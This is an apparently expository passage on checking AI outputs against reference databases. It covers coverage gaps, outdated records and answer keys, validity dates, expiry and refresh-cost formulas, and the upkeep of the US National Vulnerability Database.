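Encyclopedias are weak on numbers, but Data Commons consists mainly of them. It is Google's collection of public statistics from sources such as the United Nations and national census offices. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it with Google's Gemma models, when it held more than 250 billion data points. They called the resulting system DataGemma.

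In the first method, the model writes an answer and adds a question for Data Commons beside each statistic. If Data Commons returns a figure, the reader sees it next to the model's own. The team wrote 101 test queries, 96 of them about public statistics. Data Commons responded to only 23% to 24% of the models' questions. The paper's tables suggest higher shares. They list 366 returned statistics and 793 questions for the smaller model (46%), and 114 and 407 for the larger one (28%).

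The most common reason for an empty result was that Data Commons lacked the dataset, which happened for 30% of the smaller model's questions and 37% of the larger model's. It could not interpret another 6% and 19%, respectively, which is closer to a failed lookup than a missing record. Data Commons covers the United States in much more depth than other countries, so queries about the rest of the world would probably have failed more often.

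When Data Commons did return a figure, it was right about 58% of the time. In most of the errors, the system returned a related figure that did not answer the question, often because it lacked the right one. Suppose an answer gives the correct asthma rate for a town, but the database has only the rate for the surrounding county. A checker that accepts the county figure as a match will wrongly report a contradiction, which is more dangerous than an empty result because readers will trust it more.

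The second method retrieves tables from Data Commons and gives them to a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes the answer. Only 24% to 29% of the answers used statistics from Data Commons, but about 99% of the figures in those answers were accurate. The evaluators compared the figures with the retrieved tables, so this mainly shows that the model copied numbers correctly. The conclusions it drew from the figures were right 72% to 76% of the time.

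A current model would probably ask better questions than those older ones, but it could not retrieve a dataset that the store lacks. Google has since made Data Commons available to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to data, as Shah (2025) describes in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*. The service still does not support questions about events, or about entities other than places, according to Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, which Google updated in November 2026. The US Census Bureau has built a similar service, but it does not yet cover all of the bureau's data, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*.

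Google does not seem to have published a newer coverage test. The nearest recent figure is for models without a data store. Loupia (2026), in *L'ONU s'allie à Google pour préparer ses données mondiales*, reports that six language models averaged 21.2% accuracy on global development indicators in a test by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. This is a good reason to check the models' statistics, but it does not show how many of them a checker could find in a reference database.

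### Knowledge graphs and databases

The formula p × c also applies to the usual scoring of programs that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which counts a true prediction as an error if the test data lacks it. As a result, a less accurate program can score higher than a more accurate one. If 90% of one program's predictions are true but the test data contains only half of the true ones, it scores 45%. If 70% of a second program's predictions are true, but they concern well-recorded facts and the test data contains 80% of the true ones, it scores 56%.

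KGValidator, Boylan and colleagues' tool, avoids this by letting a language model answer "true", "false" or "not enough information" after checking documents, Wikidata or the web. But if its Wikidata search returns nothing, the tool issues a warning and relies on what the model learned in training. A claim that Wikidata doesn't cover can therefore still be marked "true".

Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested how well language models check facts, using 13,530 facts from three knowledge graphs. The models judged the facts from memory, with the help of web documents, and by majority vote. Web documents helped only some of the time, and voting did not consistently beat single models. Shami and colleagues conclude that the models they tested, which were commercial systems and fairly small open ones, are not reliable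 enough for real use. They also compare earlier methods. Methods that use only the graph assume it is complete in the area being checked, so they count a missing link as evidence against a fact. Methods that search outside sources count either a contradiction or a failed search against a fact, so they still penalize claims for missing evidence even though they have more material to search.

Ordinary databases have a different kind of gap, since they may lack the information needed to judge a claim. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) contains 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. The data behind each claim averages 4.6 million records, more than any model could read, so a checker has to write database queries. The data supports 12,855 of the claims, contradicts 16,529 and cannot settle 23,984.

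A database of California schools supports the claim that five named towns have the lowest enrolment. It has no column for home schooling, so it can't settle whether most families in Hyampom, one of the five, teach their children at home. More than half of the unsettled claims are of this type. The others are opinions or statements about what would have happened in different circumstances.

ClaimDB therefore makes a local closed-world assumption, treating each database as complete in its rows but incomplete in its columns. The claim about the five towns is true only if no small school is missing from the table. The benchmark counts it as true because it judges claims against a fixed copy of the data, but a checker using a live database would need a completeness statement before it could count the claim as true. Readers can spot a missing column from the table's headings, but nothing in the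 table shows that a row is missing, even though its absence can change a ranking or an average.

It is hard for models to recognise that a claim is unsettled, even when the absence of the relevant column is visible. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the 30 models tested, labelled 22% of these unsettled claims as supported or contradicted.

### Fabrications among the unsettled claims

If a checker never counts a lack of evidence as an error, it can let invented claims through as unsettled. FEVER's cautious rule gives "Shakira is Canadian" the same label as a true but obscure claim. ClaimDB is a more extreme case because GPT-5 invented all 23,984 of its "insufficient" claims on request, including the one about home schooling in Hyampom. A checker that passed every claim with that label would pass all of these.

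The DataGemma results support this objection most strongly. Where Data Commons returned a figure, the smaller model's own numbers were right only 5% of the time and the larger model's 17%. If the models were no more accurate where Data Commons had no figure, at least 83% of the numbers it could not check were wrong, and a reader would have been right to distrust all of them.

It is harder to tell with LLMpedia whether the unsettled claims are false. Saeed and Razniewski argue that GPT-5-mini does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence simply doesn't cover its true claims about them. Their data doesn't establish this. In the random sample checked against Wikipedia, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 68%, if every unsettled claim is false, to almost 99%, if every one is true. Their more careful companion paper on the project's website, *LLMPEDIA*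 (2026), says that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination.

Two of the study's comparisons suggest that some of the unsettled claims are inventions. On subjects that all the models wrote about, Wikipedia supported 89% of GPT-5-mini's claims but only 79% of those by Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from Meta. The published precision figures imply that about 10% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 17% of Llama's were unsettled. Gaps in Wikipedia can't easily explain this difference, because the subjects were the same. Llama may have picked more obscure details, but Wikipedia also contradicted about three times as many of its claims, so it was probably inventing more too.

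In the other comparison, GPT-5-mini listed the facts it was confident about before writing the article. The share of refuted claims fell from 4.5% to 3.4%, and the share of unsettled claims fell from 5.8% to 2.9%. Some of the dropped claims were presumably guesses, but the model may also have left out true facts it was unsure of.

Counting every unsettled claim as false would catch these inventions, but it could also reject many true claims. *LLMPEDIA* shows GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, from which the checker took ten claims. Wikipedia supported four, refuted none and left six unsettled. Selected websites supported five of those six, so counting all six as false would have rejected five true claims to catch at most one false one. This article was chosen for a demonstration and can't show how often this happens. Across the random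 sample, the websites left more claims unsettled than Wikipedia did, partly because they had to cover more obscure subjects.

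## Outdated records

An outdated record can lead a checker to the wrong verdict on a claim, while a missing record leaves the claim unverified. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, describe a question set from May 2023 whose answer key lists China as the most populated country. The answer is now India, so a checker using this key would report that a correct answer contradicts the record.

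### Three kinds of delay

A reference database can be out of date in three ways. A late entry is a new item that nobody has added yet. A late update is a changed fact that the database still records in its old form. A late removal is an item that the database still lists after an authority has withdrawn it. The table shows which errors result if the checker refuses items missing from an allow-list and permits items missing from a deny-list.

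| | Allow-list (approved suppliers) | Deny-list (persons under sanctions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Late entry** | False alarm: the checker refuses a newly approved supplier. | False approval: a newly barred person gets paid. |
| **Late update** | Either error: a supplier changes banks, and the checker refuses its new account but passes its old one. | Either error: the checker misses a barred firm under its new name, or stops an innocent firm that has moved into its old address. |
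| **Late removal** | False approval: a supplier that has lost its approval still gets paid. | False alarm: the checker stops a payment to someone whom the government has taken off the list. |

A late entry is a temporary gap, so the coverage formulas given earlier apply to it. Late updates and late removals leave outdated records, which are harder to notice. When a checker finds no match, it can search a second store or escalate, but it stops searching when it finds an outdated record because the record looks like an answer. Escalating every no match would therefore help a newly approved supplier whose record hasn't been entered yet, but it wouldn't prevent payment to a supplier that lost its approval last week and is still listed as approved.

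Withdrawals are especially easy to miss when a database stores them separately from the items they cancel. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) lists recalls that override drug approvals, rulings that overturn precedents and software patches that make security warnings obsolete. In one collection of 2,300 documents, a search about a vulnerability found the original warning but ranked the note announcing the patch 420th, because the note used different words. The system answered that nobody had fixed the problem.

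The AI system and the reference database can also be out of date in the same way. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked an older model, Llama 2, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, and a 2019 copy of an encyclopedia would have supported that answer. The model's own uncertainty is little help in detecting such errors. The existing detection methods the researchers tried scored 0.49 to 0.57 at distinguishing facts that had changed since training from facts that had not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained for this purpose on the models' internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95.

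### How fast records go out of date

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how much of a copied database is current on average. Suppose a record changes at random at an average rate λ, and its keeper refreshes it at regular intervals of length T. The probability that it is still current at time t after a refresh is e^(−λt). Averaging this from one refresh to the next gives

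average freshness = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If records change once every two years on average, λ is 0.5 per year.

| Refresh interval | Share current on average | Share current just before a refresh |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 79% | 61% |
| Three months | 94% | 88% |
| One month | 98% | 96% |
| One day | 99.9% | 99.9% |

When refreshes are much more frequent than changes, the outdated share of records is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate at which a record changes and T is the time between refreshes. Refreshing twice as often therefore halves the outdated share, but whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources each refresh takes.

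Even a reference database that is 98% current can produce many wrong verdicts. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, and the database has a record for every claim. About 20 of the 980 correct claims will conflict with an outdated record. If the database also contradicts all 20 wrong claims, about half of the contradictions the checker reports will be false alarms.

The formula assumes that each refresh makes every record current. If the source is behind by a time d, the average freshness is multiplied by e^(−λd). With λ at 0.5, monthly refreshes from a source that runs six months late keep only about 76% of records current. Yearly refreshes from a source with no delay would keep slightly more current.

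The other main assumption is that changes come at random. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the times between changes closely followed the pattern expected from random changes. But daily visits were too infrequent to show how often the fastest pages changed, and four months was too short to study pages that rarely change. Cho and Garcia-Molina also acknowledged that some pages might change on a regular schedule.

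Reference data often changes on a regular schedule, which can make the formula badly wrong. If a tax table changes every 1 January, a copy refreshed every 2 January is outdated for one day a year, while a copy refreshed every 31 December is current for only one day a year. The formula gives 63% for both. Changes can also come in bursts, as when an election replaces a whole cabinet and makes dozens of records wrong at once. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (Li, Cline and Loguinov, 2016) extends the analysis to changes and refreshes that do not follow the random pattern.

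An average rate of change can also hide large differences between records. Suppose 90% of a store's records never change and the other 10% change five times a year, so the average is still 0.5 changes per record per year. Yearly refreshing keeps 92% of the store current, but only 20% of the records that change. A checker that mostly handles claims about prices or office-holders would mostly use the records that change, and only 20% of those would be current.

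Some reference databases go out of date very slowly. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) rechecked Thai legal questions that they had based on the laws of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations were outdated, or about one change per citation every 86 years.

### Answer keys that have gone out of date

Jiang and colleagues measured the same problem in five widely used sets of factual questions. They first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program searched the web for the current answers, starting with Wikipedia. Eight language models answered the questions, and an automatic judge compared each model's answer with the answer key and the answer found on the web.

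Their Dataset Drift Score is the share of time-sensitive questions for which the key's answer differs from the web's. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share for which a model's answer matches the web but not the key, so the model loses a point for a correct answer. The ranges in the table's last column cover the eight models.

| Question set | Time-sensitive questions | Share of these with an outdated key | Share of these where a current answer counts as wrong |
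|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2% | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 14% | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10% | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 20% | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11% | 28% | 11–22% |

A third measure, the Temporal Alignment Gap, is a model's accuracy against the web minus its accuracy against the key. It was positive in 70% of cases, meaning that the model's answers matched the present-day web more often than they matched the key.

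The drift figures are probably too high. When people reviewed 105 of the web answers, they judged only 89.5% to be accurate, so some keys must have been counted as outdated because the search went wrong. Some keys may also have been wrong from the start. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect answers in TruthfulQA's key.

The 64% figure for BoolQ is especially doubtful. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions, so nearly two-thirds of the answers would have had to flip. The figure also conflicts with the paper's finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of these questions. If only 36% of the reference answers were still right, the model must have been right where the reference answer was wrong on at least 42% of the questions, but the paper reports 17%. Unless these numbers come from different runs, the true share of outdated answers must be much lower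 than 64%.

The effect on a model's total score is small, because most questions are not time-sensitive. Even if the estimates are taken at face value, outdated keys affect less than 1% of all questions in TriviaQA and about 9% in BoolQ. But the errors mostly penalise models with newer knowledge. GPT-4o-mini, which gave the most current answers on all five sets, also had the highest misleading rate on four of them. A company that uses a fixed key to compare an old model with its replacement could therefore mark the new model's correct answers as wrong.

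Anyone who checks outputs against a fixed answer key can avoid much of the problem of outdated answers by putting the date in the question. "Which country had the most people in 2020?" will still have the same answer in ten years. If the question has to be about the present, the checker should look the answer up again when an output conflicts with the key.

### Dates of validity

A more general remedy is to store the period for which each record is valid. In the supplier store used earlier, the record for Arden might read "approved from 1 March 2024 to 30 June 2026". Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes a store that keeps every replaced record, fills in its end date and links it to the new record.

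Such a store can also keep the date each change was entered. Suppose Arden's approval ended on 30 June but a clerk did not enter this until 5 July. If the checker passed a payment on 2 July, that was a false approval, and the two dates show that late data entry caused it rather than a fault in the checker.

With these dates in place, a lookup has three steps:

1. Work out which date the claim is about.
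2. Find the record whose period of validity includes that date.
3. Compare the claim with that record, or return a no match if there isn't one.

The right record is often an older one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a Thai case from 2014 in which a woman claimed her late sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the law at the time did not count siblings as heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a checker with only the current text would mark the court's decision wrong. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions in the study cite law that has since changed.

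They also had thirteen language models answer questions from such cases, and marked the answers out of 10 by the standards of the Thai bar examination. When the models read today's text of an amended section instead of the version that applied, the average score fell by 0.25 points. It fell by 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule, and did not fall where only the wording had changed. A checker that compares only section numbers would miss the problem, because both versions have the same number.

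Ordinary search alone often fails to find the current version of a record. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) put old and new versions of real facts into one store, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for, and asked 468 questions about the latest version. A search for similar text ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Two language models answering from the top five results were right 56% and 61% of the time. When shown the year of each record, both were right 96% of the time.

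Sorting the results by date without showing the dates worked much less well. It put the current version first 93% of the time, but the old one was usually still in the list, and one model's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. Overwriting old versions raised accuracy to about 98% without dates. But a store that overwrites its records can't be used to check claims about the past, and overwriting requires identifying which records describe the same fact. When later records used short names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, a program that looked for full names put the current version first only 17% of the time, down from 97%.

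A publication date helps less when the model sees only the old version. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave models a document with outdated advice and asked about a time when the advice still held and a time when it no longer did. Changing the date of the question made little difference to the answers. When the researchers stated when the advice had stopped applying, one large model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and another in 47 to 50, depending on the format. Murshed's models could pick the newer of two records, but a publication date alone doesn't show when a document stopped being valid.

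Language models are also poor at noticing that they have the wrong version. Sobhani, Bari and Shatabda (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine recent models on Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025. The models recognised that the supplied version did not apply to the question only 26.7% of the time. It seems better to let ordinary software compare the dates before a model sees the text.

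*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for Chinese official documents that first removes expired and replaced texts, then declines to answer if too little valid evidence remains. On 200 questions it scored 97.7, against 88.1 for a standard document-search service. The company ran this test itself, and the two systems also differ in their search methods and language models, so date filtering may explain only part of the gap. A wrongly extracted date can also cause the filter to remove the document that answers the question, so the system excludes a text only when confidence in the date is high.

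### When the end date is missing

An empty end-date field can mean that a record is still valid or that nobody has entered its withdrawal. A checker that always assumes the record is valid is applying the closed-world assumption to withdrawals, treating any that isn't recorded as not having happened. When a withdrawal was never entered, the checker gives a definite but wrong verdict.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied outdated records using technical standards for the internet. Four language models were given summaries of an old standard and the one that replaced it, and judged answers that cited the old one. For 24 of the replacements, the researchers deleted the link between the two standards from the official record, so that the record listed the old standard as "in force".

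| Model | Errors caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Errors caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Rewording the entry as "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

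Validity dates help only if the search uses them. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, and found that it correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid. Its default search did not use these marks and put the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use them, this rose to 83%.

### Expiry

A database can give a record an expiry date even when nobody knows when the record will stop being true. Once the record has gone too long without confirmation, the checker ignores it and reports no match. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes expiry times as the standard way to keep temporary copies of data reasonably fresh, but impractical for applications that need very recent data.

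Under the freshness model, a record that may have at most a 5% chance of being outdated should expire after a time L for which 1 − e^(−λL) = 0.05. That is about 37 days for a record that changes every two years on average, and about a year for one that changes every 20 years. A store should therefore set expiry times separately for each kind of record. A completeness statement also needs an expiry date because it covers only a limited period.

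Under this rule, 95% of the records that expire are still correct. On an allow-list, expiry reduces false approvals but causes false alarms until someone confirms the records. On a deny-list, the same rule can be dangerous. If a barred person's entry expires and the checker permits payments when it finds no match, that person gets paid. An expired deny-list entry should trigger a new check and block the payment in the meantime.

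### Live lookup

A checker can query the original source during each check instead of keeping a copy. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, shows an AI agent doing this in October 2026. The exam applied the law as of 1 April, so the agent requested each statute as it stood on that date from the government's online law service. Live lookup works best when the source can also return past versions, as this service can.

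Most web pages show only their present content, which may have changed since the AI system wrote its answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, describes this problem with weather forecasts and school closures. A summary could be correct when Google produced it but appear wrong when the researchers fetched the cited page. The researchers excluded such cases, among them 25 summaries about jobs, education, technology and shopping that contained 248 claims. They searched for these cases by keyword, so they may have missed others. If an AI system saved a dated copy of each page it used, a checker could test the claim against the page's content at the time.

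## The cost of keeping a reference database current

Validity dates, expiry rules and frequent refreshes all reduce the harm from outdated records, but they take work. In *VDB Woes*, a blog post about software vulnerability databases, Jericho (2026) says the two main burdens are the time it takes to analyse each entry, which determines how large the team has to be, and a workload that never ends and keeps growing.

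### What upkeep involves

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs and anyone can use for free, is an unusually well-documented example. A checker can use it as a deny-list by searching it for known flaws before an AI agent installs software. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), researchers and vendors submit flaws to a public list called CVE, and the NVD automatically copies each new record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record by adding a severity score, the type of flaw, references, and the affected products and versions.

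Finding changes is easy for the NVD because the submissions arrive in one place, but it is much harder in medicine. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* describes a search for new evidence on four Spanish guidelines, four to five years after their original searches. It retrieved 39,136 references. For a sample of 113 of the 249 recommendations, 69 references were important and 25 recommendations potentially needed an update. If the other recommendations were similar, the search returned about 260 references for each important one.

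Entering a record can require judgement. The Office of Inspector General had its own specialists score 69 vulnerabilities twice, with a different person each time, and the two assessments matched completely for only 8. NIST replied that its analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks every score. The training and checks presumably make the scores more consistent but also more expensive.

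NVD analysts spend most of their time on the product statement, because it uses standard names from a dictionary that NIST alone maintains. If a product isn't in the dictionary, the work takes longer. Even large vendors struggle with the format, so analysts often redo the vendors' entries. Outsiders have had to propose changes by email. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote such statements for a few months in 2024 and then stopped, partly because they took so long.

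Until an analyst adds the statement naming the affected products, a search by product may find nothing even though the NVD holds the record, and the agent then installs the vulnerable software.

Someone also has to remove withdrawn records and revise changed ones. NIST used to re-analyse every record that changed after enrichment, but since April 2026 it has done so only when it knows the change materially affects its analysis. The checker also needs re-testing, because changes to names or search software can break lookups that used to work. As calculated earlier, showing that it finds 99.9% of valid items takes about 3,000 known-good items, which also go out of date.

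### The price of a record

Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated that a statement in a knowledge graph cost $2 to $6 if people wrote it and 1 to 15 cents if a program extracted it. Language models have since made automatic extraction much cheaper, but careful human work is still expensive.

The NVD cost an estimated $260 or more per enriched record in 2023. CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the total, so the whole database cost roughly $7.6 million. NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, so it enriched at most about 29,000 in 2023.

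Most of the $260 probably didn't pay for analysts' work on the records themselves. The Office of Inspector General found at least 21,000 enrichment tasks that both NIST and CISA had done, and estimated that NIST had spent about $200,000 on them. That is less than $10 per task, with up to four tasks per record. The $260 also has to cover training, software, answering emails and a website from which users download 22 terabytes a day. A company that budgets only for data entry could badly underestimate the cost of running its own reference database.

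### How low coverage moves the cost to reviewers

A company can save money by entering fewer records, but it then has more unmatched cases to review. If a person reviews every no match, the yearly cost of reviewing valid items is

N(1 − c)r

where N is the number of valid items checked per year, c is coverage and r is the cost of one review, assuming that the lookup makes no mistakes. With 100,000 valid references a year and $10 per review, 98% coverage costs $20,000 and 90% coverage costs $100,000. Raising coverage from 98% to 99% would save $10,000 a year, so it is worth doing if the extra records cost less than that to add and maintain.

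A record is worth adding if it costs less than the number of future lookups it will match, multiplied by r. If r is $10, a $5 record for a paper with a 1% chance of one future citation saves only 10 cents on average. Popular items should therefore come first. A reviewer who has just established that an unmatched paper is real has already done most of the work of creating a record, so it makes sense to add one.

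Human review is slow. In Xu and colleagues' study, 16 people spent a month reviewing flagged citations, or roughly an hour per citation if they worked full time. An automated scan is far cheaper, at about $0.04 per paper in Russinovich and colleagues' study, but it can leave unresolved cases for people to review.

Reviewers can at least start with the papers that have the most unmatched citations. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a manual check of 2,950 papers that each had at least one unmatched citation, which found hallucinated citations in 295. Of the 168 papers with three or more unmatched citations, 96 had hallucinated citations. Reviewers who started with those 168 would find about a third of the affected papers after checking less than 6% of the total. They would then have to check about 14 papers to find each additional one.

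### The vulnerability backlog

Enrichment of NVD records almost stopped in February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed shortly after CISA had ended its financial contributions. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Office of Inspector General calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, while a fully trained team working on nothing else could have managed about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

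Even some urgent records were late. Of 226 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, 34% were not analyzed within one weekday, the standard the evaluators considered reasonable.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw in the NVD. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are exploiting and to those in critical software or software the federal government uses. NIST moved the backlog from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the submitter had already scored. The Office of Inspector General had estimated that reducing scoring would free about $800,000 over two years, though NIST's lawyers argued that the law requires NIST to score flaws in open-source software.

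The new labels show a checker which records lack analysis and could therefore be missed in a search by product.

Users now have to take on the work that NIST no longer does. The Office of Inspector General notes that without timely enrichment, they have to analyse flaws themselves or turn to other sources, such as commercial products. If 1,000 companies each spend $10 on a task that one NIST analyst could have done for $10, NIST saves $10 and the companies spend $10,000 in total.

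Demand has also grown faster than expected. The evaluation, published in May 2026, projected that the year's total would pass 60,000 vulnerabilities, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by mid-November. AI is part of the reason. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April that tools based on language models were largely responsible for growth in the number of product names the NVD has to maintain.

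### How often to refresh

A company that keeps its own copy of a source has to decide how often to update it. Let K be the cost of one refresh, T the time between refreshes, λ the rate at which a record changes, and L the loss per year if the whole store were outdated. L depends on the price of each wrong verdict. Refreshes cost K/T per year. When they are frequent, the outdated share averages about λT/2, as the freshness formula showed, so the yearly cost is roughly

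C = K/T + LλT/2

The cost is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + Lλ/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2K/(Lλ))

If a refresh costs $500, records change once every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and L is $40,000, then T = √(1,000/20,000) = 0.224 years, or about 82 days. Refreshing then costs about $2,240 a year, and outdated records cost about the same. Daily refreshing would cost $182,500 a year.

The estimates don't have to be very accurate. Refreshing twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25%. The formula uses the square root of L, so a company would have to misjudge L by a factor of four to make a mistake that large.

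K should include only the costs of a refresh that don't depend on how much has changed, such as searching for changes and re-testing the checker. Entering a changed record costs about the same whether the company finds the change this month or next, so this cost has little effect on the best interval between refreshes.

The approximation works only if few records change between refreshes. The exact condition for the lowest cost is

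1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT) = Kλ/L

which gives 85 days in the example, close to the 82 above. If K is at least L/λ, here $80,000, this equation has no solution and refreshing never pays. The reason is that a refreshed record stays correct for only two years on average, so one refresh of the whole store can't prevent more than two years' losses. The approximate formula would still recommend a refresh every 2.8 years.

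Like the freshness formula, it fails when changes follow a calendar. It also doesn't suit a store where a few records could cause most of the loss. Those records need their own shorter interval.

### How fast clinical guidance ages

The rate of change is often the hardest number to find, but some measurements exist in medicine. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. NICE searched for new evidence every week and updated individual recommendations when necessary. The recommendations lasted a median of 739 days, but those about drugs lasted a median of only 335 days.

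The table gives yearly rates based on this and other evidence, and the results of applying the formula to them with the same K and L as before. The rates for the COVID-19 recommendations come from the study's counts of updates and withdrawals. The other rates assume that changes occur at random.

| Records | Changes per record per year | Best refresh interval |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 drug recommendations | 0.71 | 69 days |
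| All COVID-19 recommendations | 0.56 | 77 days |
| Earlier NICE guidelines, each counted as a whole | 0.14 | 155 days |
| Recommendations in the Spanish guidelines | 0.055 | about 250 days |
| Citations of Thai law | 0.012 | about 530 days |

COVID-19 guidance changed about ten times as fast as the Spanish recommendations, which covered depression, childhood obesity, prostate cancer and stroke. A hospital that checked all its guidance at the same interval would check some of it too late and waste money checking the rest too often.

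The COVID-19 changes, however, were clustered. A quarter of the recommendations changed or disappeared between day 739 and day 781, probably because NICE withdrew many at once. At a constant rate with the same median of 739 days, that would have taken until about day 1,478. A hospital's copy could therefore have gone from nearly current to badly outdated from one month to the next.

NICE took 29 days on average to publish an update after deciding one was necessary. At an average of 0.56 changes per recommendation a year, that delay alone leaves about 4% of recommendations outdated at any time, however often a hospital refreshes its copy.

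### Records written by language models

Language models can write records very cheaply. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced 101 million statements from memory for $3,500. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), the larger GPT-4.1 produced 100 million for $14,136, or about 0.014 cents each. That is at least 70 times cheaper than the automatic methods Paulheim studied.

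An automatic check of 1,000 statements from the GPT-4.1 collection found 75.5% true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false, while a manual check of 100 found 75% true and 14% false. In the earlier collection, only 31% were true and 61% were plausible. Current models would probably do better, but even a 2% error rate would put two million false statements into a store of 100 million.

Saeed and Razniewski found that having GPT-5-mini first list facts and state its confidence raised precision by 1.6 percentage points but cost about a third more, so they did not use this step for their million articles.

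Databases written by AI models also need their identifiers repaired. The GPT-4.1 collection used 936,000 names for types of relation, and merging reduced these to 381,000. In Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia, two towns named only as "Dresden" can end up as one entry. A checker would then compare a claim about one town with facts about the other.

Models can also suggest records to fill gaps in a store. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this by looking for patterns. If two drugs inhibit the same virus and the store lists one of them as a treatment for it, the program suggests that the other treats it too. To test the program, the researchers hid about 12,000 records from a graph based on Wikidata. The program generated 9 million candidates, which included 71% of the hidden records. After a filter removed most candidates, 42% of the hidden records remained.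 On a sparse graph built by a language model, only 5% remained.

A language model then judged a sample of candidates and scored an F1 of 0.91 on the Wikidata-based graph, but half the candidates in that test were true. In the filtered pool, only about one in 500 was a hidden record. If the model accepted 91% of the hidden records and 9% of everything else, it would add about 4,600 hidden records and 235,000 others. Some of the others might be true facts that the graph had never contained, but someone would have to check them.

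### When the store absorbs the errors

False records are especially harmful if the model that wrote them, or a similar one, also writes the outputs being checked. Suppose a model adds a false record that Ilse Marchetti, the engineer in the earlier example, retired in 1994. When an AI system later makes the same error in a biography, the checker finds a supporting record and passes the claim. Without that record, the checker would at least have reported no match.

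Hallucinated entries can also end up in databases that nobody meant to fill with AI output, such as Google Scholar. *HalluCitation Matters* warns that reference-management tools may contain them too.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that answers questions from a store, writes its answers back and never deletes anything. The stores tended to end up either mostly clean or almost entirely false. When every record the model retrieved was false, it repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% for those it knew best. The main runs started with 90% of records false, far more than a sensible operator would accept, and selected records at random. Selecting them by similarity instead changed the share of runs that ended badly by 50 percentage points, so the results can't predict how often real stores will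 fail.

The simulations are more useful for comparing remedies. A filter that admitted only consistent records made matters worse where most records were already false, because it reinforced the false majority. The timing of checks against outside evidence mattered more than their number, since the first few steps largely determined whether a store ended up mostly true or mostly false. This suggests checking records heavily when a store is new.

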